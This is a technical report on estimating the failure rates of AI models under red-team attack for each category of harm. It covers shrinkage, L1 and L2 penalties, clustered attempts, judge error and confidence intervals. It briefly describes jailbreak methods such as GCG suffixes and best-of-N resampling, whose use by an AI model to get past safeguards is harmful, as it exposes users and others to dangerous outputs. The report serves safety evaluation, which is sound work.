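# Estimating many safety-failure rates from few red-team attempts: what shrinkage and sparsity penalties can and cannot do

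## What is being estimated, and from how much data

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. Testers write prompts, or run software that writes them, to try to make a model explain how to build a weapon, give away private data or obey an instruction hidden in a web page. A person or another model then judges the reply. Red teams used to look mainly for new kinds of attack, but they now also produce numbers, usually the share of attacks that succeeded. Developers often break this share down by kind of harm, because a model that refuses questions about pathogens may still help with fraud.

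Four hundred attacks give a decent estimate of one overall failure rate, but divided among forty kinds of harm, they leave an average of ten attacks for each. Statisticians estimating many quantities from little data often use regularisation, the general name for methods that keep estimates closer to some default than the data alone would put them. Whether this helps with failure rates depends on how much data there is per unknown. "Data per unknown" has at least three meanings in the literature, and they can give very different numbers for the same set of attacks.

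### Categories, attempts and failure rates

The goal is to estimate a model's failure rate in each of K categories of harm or misbehaviour. An attempt is one trial of the model, scored as a failure if the attacker succeeds and as no failure otherwise. Category k has n_k attempts, of which x_k are failures, and the K categories have N attempts in total. The failure rate p_k is the probability that an attempt in category k is a failure under the stated attack procedure and scoring rule.

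The definition of p_k includes the attack procedure and the scoring rule. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate estimates a population quantity, which is undefined until someone specifies the distribution of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack and the criterion of success. They also separate the criterion from the human or machine judge that applies it, often badly. Here p_k is the rate at which the stated scoring rule records failures, so it includes the judge's errors. If the judge misses a tenth of the real failures, p_k is a tenth too low as a measure of harm, and more attempts with the same judge will not reveal the error.

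A failure rate per attempt is also different from the chance that a model breaks at all. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures for Shade, an automated search for attacks: the fraction of individual attempts that drew a harmful response, and the fraction of scenarios in which any attempt did. In several domains, cyber among them, attempts rarely succeeded, yet a persistent search could still find a working path in most scenarios. The two findings are compatible. If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, at least one of n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 2% that is 18% over ten attempts and 87% over a hundred. (A search that learns from its misses does not make independent attempts, so the formula is only a guide there.)

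### The running example

All the calculations that follow use the same invented test suite, which has K = 40 categories. The true failure rate is 2% in 36 of them and 30% in the other 4. The testers do not know these rates, how many categories have each rate, or which ones they are. They make n = 10 attempts in each category, for a total of N = 400.

The mean of the forty true rates is 4.8%. The between-category variance, written A, is the average squared distance of the true rates from that mean:

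A = [36 × (0.02 − 0.048)² + 4 × (0.30 − 0.048)²] / 40 = 0.00706

The four bad categories account for nine tenths of this sum. The suite is designed so that most categories are nearly safe and nearly alike, and the few exceptions are the ones a safety team most needs to find.

### Squared error, bias and variance

The obvious estimate of p_k is x_k / n_k, the failures divided by the attempts in that category. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of average the direct estimator because it uses no data from any other group, and "direct estimate" has the same meaning here. With ten attempts, the estimate can only be a multiple of 10%, so it cannot be exactly right in 36 of the 40 categories.

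The squared error of an estimate is the square of its distance from the true rate. Suppose the testers could repeat the whole exercise many times with fresh attempts. The estimates for one category would scatter. Their bias is the gap between their average and the true rate, and their variance is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The expected squared error splits exactly into the two:

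expected squared error = bias² + variance

The direct estimate has no bias, so all of its error is variance. If the attempts are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the variance of the direct estimate, called its sampling variance, is p_k(1 − p_k) / n_k. With ten attempts, this is 0.00196 in a category with a 2% failure rate and 0.021 in one with a 30% rate. The average over the forty categories is 0.00386, and its square root, 6.2 percentage points, is larger than the mean failure rate.

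At the opposite extreme, a tester could ignore the breakdown and report 4.8% for every category. If the 4.8% were known exactly, these estimates would have bias but no variance, and their average squared error would equal A, which is 0.00706. The direct estimates are therefore somewhat more accurate at ten attempts per category. At one attempt per category, their average squared error would be 0.0386, more than five times that of the flat 4.8%, although the flat estimate would not show which four categories are dangerous.

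Fogliato and colleagues judge estimators by expected squared error, averaged over groups with equal weight, and this report uses the same measure unless otherwise noted. The measure is convenient but not obviously right for safety work. It penalizes underestimating a failure rate by five points the same as overestimating it by five points, and small improvements in each of 36 harmless categories can outweigh a large error in one of the other four.

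A measures real differences between categories, so more testing does not reduce it, whereas the sampling variance is noise that falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models that answer a fixed set of problems many times. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so the spread of their success probabilities is not sampling noise. If the problems instead stood in for a wider population of tasks, another draw would bring different problems, and that spread would add to the sampling noise. The forty categories here are fixed, because the aim is to learn these forty rates and the suite is not a sample of all possible harms.

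### Shrinkage and the two penalties

Shrinkage moves each direct estimate part of the way towards a common rate, usually the overall failure rate. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, describes it as a deliberate bias accepted for the sake of better performance over the group. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) has the usual formula, which in the present notation reads

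shrunken estimate = c + w_k (x_k / n_k − c), with w_k = A / (A + sampling variance of category k)

where c is the common rate. A weight of 1 leaves the direct estimate alone and a weight of 0 replaces it with c. In practice nobody knows A, and when the analyst estimates it from the spread of the same data the method has the name empirical Bayes.

An L2 penalty, also called ridge, works through the fitting criterion. Instead of choosing parameters b_1, …, b_d that fit the data as closely as possible, the analyst minimises

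misfit + λ (b_1² + … + b_d²)

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives this form for linear regression, with the sum of squared residuals as the misfit. For attempts that end in failure or no failure, the usual misfit is the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the parameters make the observed outcomes. The L2 penalty shrinks all the parameters and in general sets none of them to zero.

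An L1 penalty replaces the squares with absolute values:

misfit + λ (|b_1| + … + |b_d|)

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the method under the name lasso. He showed that in the simplest case, where the predictors are uncorrelated and on one scale, ridge multiplies each coefficient by a constant factor, while the lasso moves each one towards zero by a constant amount and stops there. Take b_k to be the departure of category k from the common rate, and consider departures of 25 and 5 percentage points. A ridge factor of one half turns them into 12.5 and 2.5. A lasso step of 6 points turns them into 19 and 0, and the second category then gets exactly the common rate. (Penalising the failure rates themselves would push them towards 0%, which is rarely a sensible default for a model under attack.)

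### Three ratios for the same attempts

The dimension-to-sample ratio is the number of unknown parameters divided by the number of observations. A low ratio means plenty of data. But what counts as a parameter or an observation depends on the task, and so does how much harm a high ratio causes.

When each category has its own rate and nothing else is fitted, there are K unknowns and N attempts. The ratio K/N is the reciprocal of the average number of attempts per category, and in the running example it is 40/400 = 0.1. Each category's count is informative only about that category's rate, so the error of a direct estimate depends on n_k and p_k and not on K. A suite of 4,000 categories with ten attempts each and the same mix of rates would have the same ratio and the same average error. Direct estimation also doesn't fail at any particular ratio, since the estimate exists and is unbiased even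 with a single attempt. But K/N can mislead because it is based on an average. If one category received 361 of the 400 attempts and the other 39 received one each, the ratio would still be 0.1, even though 39 of the 40 rates would each be estimated from a single attempt.

This ratio varies widely across published evaluations. Ye cites work that drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, a ratio of 0.0001, whereas *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) uses three samples per prompt in a protocol meant to mirror standard safety evaluation. Some designs do not fit this scheme. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the rate for a category is the share of all sampled deployment items that carry that category's label, so every item counts as an observation for every category and each rate rests on the full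 N. Red-team attempts aimed at one category count only toward that category's rate. They may also be near-copies of one another, in which case the denominator should be the effective number of attempts, which is the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information.

In a regression, the unknowns are coefficients rather than category rates. Suppose that each of the 400 attempts also used one of five attack methods and one of four languages. An analyst could fit a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of failure as a sum of coefficients. It would have 47 coefficients (one for the baseline, 39 for the categories, 4 for the methods and 3 for the languages), so the ratio of unknowns to attempts would be 47/400, or about 0.12. Each attempt bears on several of these coefficients, so an error in one can compensate for an error in another, which cannot happen with separate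 category rates. A separate coefficient for every combination of category, method and language would raise the number of unknowns to 800 and the ratio to 2. Hastie simulates a linear regression with 54 coefficients and 100 observations, a ratio of 0.54. The unpenalised coefficients are "wild but unbiased", and a suitable ridge penalty brings them much closer to the true values.

*Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (Sterzinger, 2026) covers the proportional regime, the limit in which the ratio of coefficients to observations stays fixed as both grow in number. Textbook theory for logistic regression assumes that this ratio goes to zero. When it does not, maximum likelihood (the unpenalised fit) may have no finite solution, and even when a solution exists, the textbook standard errors and tests are wrong.

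The remaining ratio comes from finance. An investor wants the asset weights that minimise a portfolio's variance. The investor uses data from T past periods to estimate a covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of assets moves together, and then inverts it. The safety counterpart would be a team that runs its entire suite T times, records K failure rates on each run, and looks for the weighted average of those rates that varies least between runs. Each run is then one observation, and the ratio is K/T. Kondor, Papp and Caccioli (2018), in *Analytic approach to variance optimization under an ℓ1 constraint*, write the ratio as r = N/T, where N is the number of assets and corresponds to K here, not to the number of attempts. Without a penalty, the estimation error grows without limit as r approaches 1, and beyond 1 the optimisation is meaningless.

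The gap between these ratios can be large. Suppose the 400 attempts came from ten runs, each with one attempt per category. The ratio for estimating the forty failure rates is 40/400 = 0.1. For estimating the weights it is 40/10 = 4, and the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. Kondor and colleagues studied portfolio weights in the proportional regime and found that an L1 penalty has no effect while data are plentiful and takes effect only once the error is already large. Applying this finding to red teaming requires showing that the two problems have more in common than the word "ratio".

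### The question, in numbers

The base case uses n = 10 attempts per category, and later sections use n = 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. The true rates don't change, so A is 0.00706 in every row.

| Attempts per category, n | All attempts, N | Ratio K/N | Average sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.0386 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.0193 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.33 | 0.0129 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.00386 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000386 |

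With one attempt per category, the noise is more than five times as large as the real differences between categories. With a thousand attempts per category, it is less than a hundredth as large as those differences, so any method has very little error left to remove. At which of these ratios does regularisation reduce the error of the forty estimates?

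## Counting independent attempts and estimating each category alone

The sampling variance formula, p_k(1 − p_k) / n_k, assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that, given the failure rate, one attempt's outcome carries no information about another's. Red-team attempts often break this assumption because testers send one prompt five times, reword one attack in twenty ways, or let an attacker learn from each refusal. The log still lists every reply as a separate attempt, so estimating a category's failure rate starts with working out how many independent attempts the log is equivalent to.

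### Repeats, variants and adaptive attacks

Suppose that testers draw ten prompts for a category and sample five replies to each, which makes 50 attempts. The model refuses some of the prompts almost every time and complies with others almost every time, so the first reply to a prompt largely predicts the other four. The correlation between two attempts on the same prompt, written ρ, measures this. It equals the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. For n attempts in clusters of m, the variance of the observed failure rate is

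[p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the second factor the design effect. Dividing the attempts made by the design effect gives the effective number:

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, the 50 attempts are equivalent to 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 50 / 3.4, or about 15, independent attempts. Sampling a hundred replies per prompt instead of five would raise this only to 16.6, and no number of replies would raise it above 10/ρ, or about 16.7. Sampling fifty different prompts once each would give the full 50, provided the prompts were not near-copies of each other.

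Measured values of ρ vary considerably. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found a median of about 0.75 on ordinary capability benchmarks. At that value, five replies to the same prompt count as 1.25 independent replies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a non-safety study of when language models name individual people, reports 0.258. With twenty runs per prompt, even that lower value reduced 2,400 runs to an effective sample size of 407.

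In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, all twenty replies received the same verdict for 72% to 82% of the prompts. At temperature zero, only 5% to 12% of prompts changed verdict between seeds, so extra samples at that setting, such as the three per prompt in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), add little.

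If a model refuses every attempt, its verdicts are perfectly stable but ρ is undefined, so testers cannot estimate ρ from stability alone or from a category with no failures. They also can't safely assume one ρ for a whole suite. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and, for one of the models, classed 89% of the 112 copyright requests as unstable but none of the 15 self-harm requests.

All of this assumes that the ten prompts represent a larger population of requests. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make the same distinction as Ye between a fixed benchmark and such a population. If the ten prompts were the whole category, only the variation within prompts would count as noise, a share 1 − ρ of the total, and the 50 attempts would be equivalent to 50 / 0.4 = 125 independent ones. Attackers write their own prompts,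 so a safety team usually needs an estimate for the larger population, where the 50 attempts are equivalent to 15.

Reworded attacks form clusters too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that benchmark prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. Even at ρ = 0.1, families of 25 cut the effective number of attempts to 29% of the nominal number.

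Adaptive attacks are a more extreme case. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adjusted in response to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the prompts are not independent and don't share a single failure rate. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or seed and carrying nothing over.

Comparisons between attacks also mislead when they set one attack's success rate per attempt against another's chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% using the best of 392 replies per prompt and another scored 31% using a single reply. In their own experiment, they sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one reply that counted as a success. Many elaborate attacks had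 scored below 60% on the same model. A best-of-fifty result counts as one attempt per prompt, with each attempt consisting of fifty tries.

Published figures do not always let readers calculate the failure rate per reply. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, with five replies sampled for each prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%. The rate per reply, which is closer to what users would encounter, cannot be calculated because the 4 is a count of prompts, not replies.

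### How the judge changes the rate

The rate p_k is what the scoring rule records. Let h be the rate of real failures, by whatever criterion the testers intended. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of harmless replies that it flags (its false-positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

p = s h + f (1 − h)

Suppose the judge in the running example has s = 90% and f = 5%. In a category with a 30% failure rate, it records 30.5%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. In a category with a 2% failure rate, it records 6.7%, and 73% of the failures it reports are false alarms. That category has 49 harmless replies for every harmful one, so even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

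Solving for h gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states for failure rates:

h = (p − f) / (s − f)

With ten attempts the result can be absurd. If the judge records no failures, the formula gives −5.9%, and the analyst has to replace it with zero. The error rates themselves also come from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval that allows for this. They write about accuracy, but the algebra is the same for failures. If people have labelled L_0 harmless replies and L_1 harmful ones, the corrected rate has variance of roughly

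[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² f(1 − f)/L_0 + h² s(1 − s)/L_1] / (s − f)²

When h is 2%, the middle term has a weight of 0.96 and the last term has a weight of 0.0004, so almost all of the labelling effort should go to harmless replies. With a hundred labelled harmless replies, uncertainty about f alone contributes a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 2% rate itself and does not shrink with more attempts.

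The correction also becomes less reliable as the judge gets worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that it is unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge barely separates harmful replies from harmless ones. Asking the judge to rate the same reply again helps only a little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by a model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

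*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model. The study then applied eight judges from these papers to identical outputs. One author labelled 1,040 of the replies, all responses to GCG (an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt), and counted 48 as harmful. The table compares five of the judges with those labels.

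| Evaluator | Recorded failure rate | Harmful replies missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.6% | – | – |
| Matching refusal phrases | 6.5% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 4.5% | 9 | 8 |

OpenAI Moderation comes within a point of the human figure although 45 of the 58 replies it flags are false alarms. An overall rate that looks right is therefore weak evidence for a judge. (The labels come from a single annotator, and the team treats them as one explicit reference and not as the truth.)

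The replies came from two models with similar rates by human labels, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation recorded 3.5% and 7.7%. Correcting these rates with its pooled error rates moves them further from the human-labelled ones, to −5% and 14%. The pooled error rates are wrong for both models because 34 of the 45 false alarms were on Llama 3's replies. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it records 60% for one and 46% for the other. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

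Some disagreements arise because the criteria differ, not because someone misapplied them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests succeeded 100% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when a model scored the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Wan and colleagues found that moving the cutoff on a single judge's five-point scale changed the failure rate from 4.6% to 1.3%, but these figures estimate two different rates because each cutoff defines failure differently.

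Shrinkage cannot remove an error that all categories share. Suppose the judge adds the same amount b to every recorded rate. Every direct estimate and the common rate c then rise by b, so the differences x_k / n_k − c stay the same, and the shrunken estimate also rises by b, whatever the weight. In the example above, the judge adds 4.7 percentage points to each safe category, which contributes 0.0022 to the expected squared error. This is more than the entire sampling variance at ten attempts with a perfect judge, which would be 0.00196. Only outside information about the judge, such as human labels, can reduce the error the judge adds.

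Errors that differ between categories look like real differences in failure rates. Most of the replies that OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged for Llama 3 were refusals of requests about bombs or weapons, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. Such errors inflate the estimate of A, so an empirical Bayes method would shrink less and preserve the errors.

### Attempts per category in published suites

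The table below gives the dimension-to-sample ratio K/N for published sets of harmful prompts, counting one attempt per prompt. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives the size of BeaverTails-Eval. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer from retrieved documents. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) takes its categories from regulations and company policies, and *SORRY-Bench* (2024) measures refusals. The 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reused come from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues.

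| Suite | Categories, K | Attempts per category | K/N | Effective attempts per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, one of its two datasets | 12 | 1,000 | 0.001 | at most 1,000 |
| Larsen's prompts, sorted by keyword | 12 | 73 on average | 0.014 | at most 15 for self-harm |
| BeaverTails-Eval | 14 | 50 on average | 0.02 | at most 50 on average |
| RAG-Safety-Bench | 20 | 20 (target) | 0.05 | at most 20 |
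| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314 | 18 on average | 0.055 | at most 18 on average |
| SORRY-Bench, base requests | 44 | 10 | 0.1 | at most 10 |
| SORRY-Bench with reworded versions | 44 | 210 | 0.005 | 16 if ρ = 0.6 |
| Chu and colleagues | 16 | 10 | 0.1 | at most 10 |

The effective counts are mostly upper limits because the correlation between different prompts in a category is unknown. SORRY-Bench includes twenty rewrites of each of its 440 requests, for example in another language or format. Counting every version puts the suite near AILuminate, with a ratio of 0.005. But each category has only ten distinct requests, and if the versions of a request correlate at 0.6, the category's 210 attempts are equivalent to about 16 independent ones. RAG-Safety-Bench likewise reuses each question under several conditions, which helps compare the conditions but adds no new questions.

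K depends on how finely the designers divide harm. AIR-Bench also has 45 broader categories, which would have 127 prompts each. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes a taxonomy with 11 categories at the top level, 34 at the second and 84 at the bottom, so for the same prompts K/N rises almost eightfold from the top level to the bottom. It reports that models with similar overall rates fail in different categories, and that they differ much more at the second level than at the first. Some of that increase would appear even between two identical models, because each rate at the second level is estimated from about a third as many prompts.

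The running example has ten attempts per category, as does the base version of SORRY-Bench. Many evaluations are smaller. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of a jailbreaking dataset at 100 to 500 prompts and cites studies that used subsets of as few as 40, which would be one prompt per category if spread over forty categories.

### Intervals from one category's own attempts

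With the attempts counted and the judge's errors known, the direct estimate x_k / n_k needs an interval around it. The textbook 95% interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

x/n ± 1.96 √[(x/n)(1 − x/n) / n]

The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations approximately follow a normal distribution. When the attempts produce no failures, the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, as if ten attempts had proved the category safe. In the running example, a category with a 2% failure rate produces no failures in ten attempts 82% of the time, and about 29 of the 40 categories would get an interval of zero width.

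Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids the problem by asking which true rates are compatible with the data, using the variance that each of those rates implies. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[x + z²/2 ± z √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The exact Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly. It includes every failure rate at which the probability of seeing at least as many failures as observed and the probability of seeing at most that many are both at least 2.5%.

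| Failures in ten attempts | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% |
| 1 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that a nominal 95% Wald interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with a hundred questions. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one did well at every sample size the researchers tried, down to three questions. The simulations drew true rates uniformly from 0 to 1, and the Wald interval performs better under those conditions than on safety data, where most rates are close to zero.

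Arawjo included rates as low as 2%. With 15 attempts, the Wald interval contained the true rate 69% of the time on average, Wilson's 96% and the exact interval 99%. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Wilson's lowest coverage was 89%, in an extreme case with 11 observations and a rate of 95%. The paper's preferred interval is Agresti–Coull, which is related to Wilson's but slightly wider, and its coverage never dropped below 92.5%.

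For the running example, the coverage follows from the binomial distribution. At ten attempts and a true rate of 2%, the Wald interval contains the true rate 18% of the time, while the Wilson and exact intervals contain it 98% of the time. At a true rate of 30%, the Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time and the exact interval 99%. The exact interval is safer if the main worry is under-reporting a danger, and it is only a few percentage points wider.

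A safety team often wants just the upper limit after a clean result. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% limit:

upper limit after 0 failures = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts, the limit is 25.9%. The exact interval in the table has a higher upper limit, 30.8%, because it reserves half of the 5% for errors at the lower limit. For larger n, the limit is about 3/n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

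| Attempts, n | Chance of no failures at a 2% rate | Chance of no failures at a 30% rate | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 49% | 78% |
| 3 | 94% | 34% | 63% |
| 10 | 82% | 3% | 26% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.3% |

With three attempts per category, a dangerous category shows no failures a third of the time. With ten attempts, the chance falls to 3% for each dangerous category, but there are four of them, so at least one shows no failures in about one exercise in nine. Bringing the upper limit on a category's failure rate below 5% takes 59 attempts without a failure, and bringing it below 2% takes 149.

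These limits apply to the recorded rate. Since p is at least s × h, dividing the limit by the judge's sensitivity gives a limit on the rate of real failures. If the judge catches 90% of real failures, a limit of 25.9% becomes 28.8%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge of AI agents handling transactions detected only about a fifth of the known types of failure. If its sensitivity for single replies were as low, the limit would exceed 100% and ten clean attempts would exclude nothing. The paper concludes that a recorded rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate when nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity.

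Correlated attempts also raise the upper limit. Treating the 50 replies to ten prompts as independent gives an upper limit of 5.8% after no failures. Putting the effective number of attempts, 14.7, into the formula gives 18%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variances, not the probability of seeing no failures. A more principled method is a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). With ρ = 0.6, the limit under that model is 14%. Both corrections show that 5.8% is much too low. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations with clustered questions and found that adjusting the Wald interval for clusters isn't enough either.

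The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. After x failures in n attempts, the average of the resulting distribution is (x + 1) / (n + 2). For a category with no failures in ten attempts, this is 8.3%, or four times the true rate in the 36 safe categories. The prior has the same effect as adding two attempts, one of them a failure, so it pulls every estimate towards 50%. Few testers believe that half of all attacks succeed in a typical category. Borrowing replaces the uniform prior with one learned from the other categories.

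### How much evidence a clean result carries

An upper limit does not say how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses about a category: that its failure rate has some elevated value p, or that it has an acceptable value r × p, where r is usually one half. A clean result on n independent attempts multiplies the odds in favour of the elevated rate by

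[(1 − p) / (1 − r p)]^n

For p = 1% and r = 0.5, it takes 138 clean attempts to halve those odds and 458 to cut them to a tenth. Kaur's figure of 299 is instead the number of attempts needed to keep the risk of falsely certifying a model that fails 1% of the time below 5%. Such a model passes 299 attempts without a failure just under 5% of the time. The same calculation gives the zero-failure limit, which is 1% after 299 clean attempts.

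The first two numbers depend on the choice of r. If the acceptable rate were zero instead of 0.5%, they would fall to 69 and 230. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes more attempts because the rates differ only by a factor of two.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. For a clean result on a fixed set of prompts, the ceiling falls as failures become rarer, because a rare failure would probably not have appeared anyway. If N_max is the largest affordable number of attempts and the testers want the odds cut to a fraction τ, the lowest rate they can certify against is roughly

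−ln τ / [N_max (1 − r)]

With 100,000 attempts, τ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.0014%. For failures rarer than that, even 100,000 attempts without a failure would not halve the odds, and Kaur argues that the evidence would have to come from something other than a larger benchmark. At such low rates, a single failure is far more informative than a run with no failures. For a suite of 520 prompts, the two are equally informative at a failure rate of 0.13%.

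The exact limit for ten attempts is 12.6%. Ten clean attempts cut the odds of a 30% rate relative to a 15% rate by a factor of about seven, but they cut the odds of a 2% rate relative to a 1% rate by only a tenth.

These calculations assume approximately independent attempts, and correlation always makes a clean result more likely at a given failure rate. With five replies per prompt and ρ = 0.6, matching 299 independent attempts takes about 1,020 attempts on 204 prompts, by the design-effect approximation. The limit also depends on the scoring rule. A stricter judge that flags borderline replies raises the recorded rate and can make a category feasible to certify again, although the certification then covers the absence of a broader class of failures.

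Testers need far fewer trials if their procedure succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, which uses invented figures, an adaptive campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both, a failure would provide no evidence, however high the success rate. To get real figures, testers would need to run the campaign against a reference model known to be unsafe. They would also need to estimate how often it succeeds against an acceptable model, which Kaur considers harder.

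Kaur audited eight existing suites and found them adequate for failures that occur about 1% of the time. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, passes all three of the standards above. But the audit uses the size of each whole suite. Divided among forty categories, 520 requests leave only 13 per category. Meeting the standard of 299 in every category would take 11,960 independent attempts. Of the suites in the table, only AILuminate has at least 299 per category. A team with 400 attempts can narrow the wide intervals above only if it also uses results from the other 39 categories to estimate each rate, which introduces some bias.

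## Shrinking failure rates towards a common value

A suite of forty categories gives a rough idea of how often the model fails overall and how much its failure rates differ between categories, which ten attempts in a single category cannot show. Shrinkage uses this information. The classic result in its favour is that it lowers the total error for normally distributed measurements, whatever the true values are. No such guarantee exists for failure counts, where the benefit depends on how the true rates are spread.

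### The James–Stein estimator

Take K unknown means θ_1, …, θ_K and one measurement X_k of each, normally distributed around θ_k with variance 1. The obvious estimate of θ_k is X_k, and its expected squared error, summed over all the means, is K. Now multiply every measurement by the same factor w, between 0 and 1. The variance of each estimate falls to w² and its bias becomes −(1 − w)θ_k, so the total is

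K w² + (1 − w)² Q, where Q = θ_1² + … + θ_K²

This is smallest at w = 1 − K / (K + Q). Nobody knows Q, but the expected value of X_1² + … + X_K² is exactly K + Q, so the data supply an estimate of the denominator. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, worked out the error of such rules exactly and found that K − 2 is a better numerator than K, or any other constant, for every set of means. Their estimator is

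estimate of θ_k = [1 − (K − 2) / (X_1² + … + X_K²)] X_k

With three or more means, its total expected squared error is below K whatever the true means are. The error is 2 when the true means are all zero and rises towards K as they move away from zero. With forty means, the error can therefore be as low as 2 instead of 40.

Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule is at least as good for every set of true values and better for some. Stein proved in 1956 that the obvious estimates are admissible only when there are one or two means to estimate. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012) gives a visual argument for this result.

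Most applications shrink towards the average of the measurements, because zero is rarely a sensible target. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* (Vassend, Sober and Fitelson) explains that the guarantee then requires at least four means. It retells the standard illustration, in which Efron and Morris took the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 times at bat. Shrinking these towards the group average of 26.5% predicted the players' later results better than the raw averages did. The quantities need not be related, so the guarantee would still hold if the share of foreign cars in Chicago were added as a nineteenth. The gain is small, however, when the true values are far apart.

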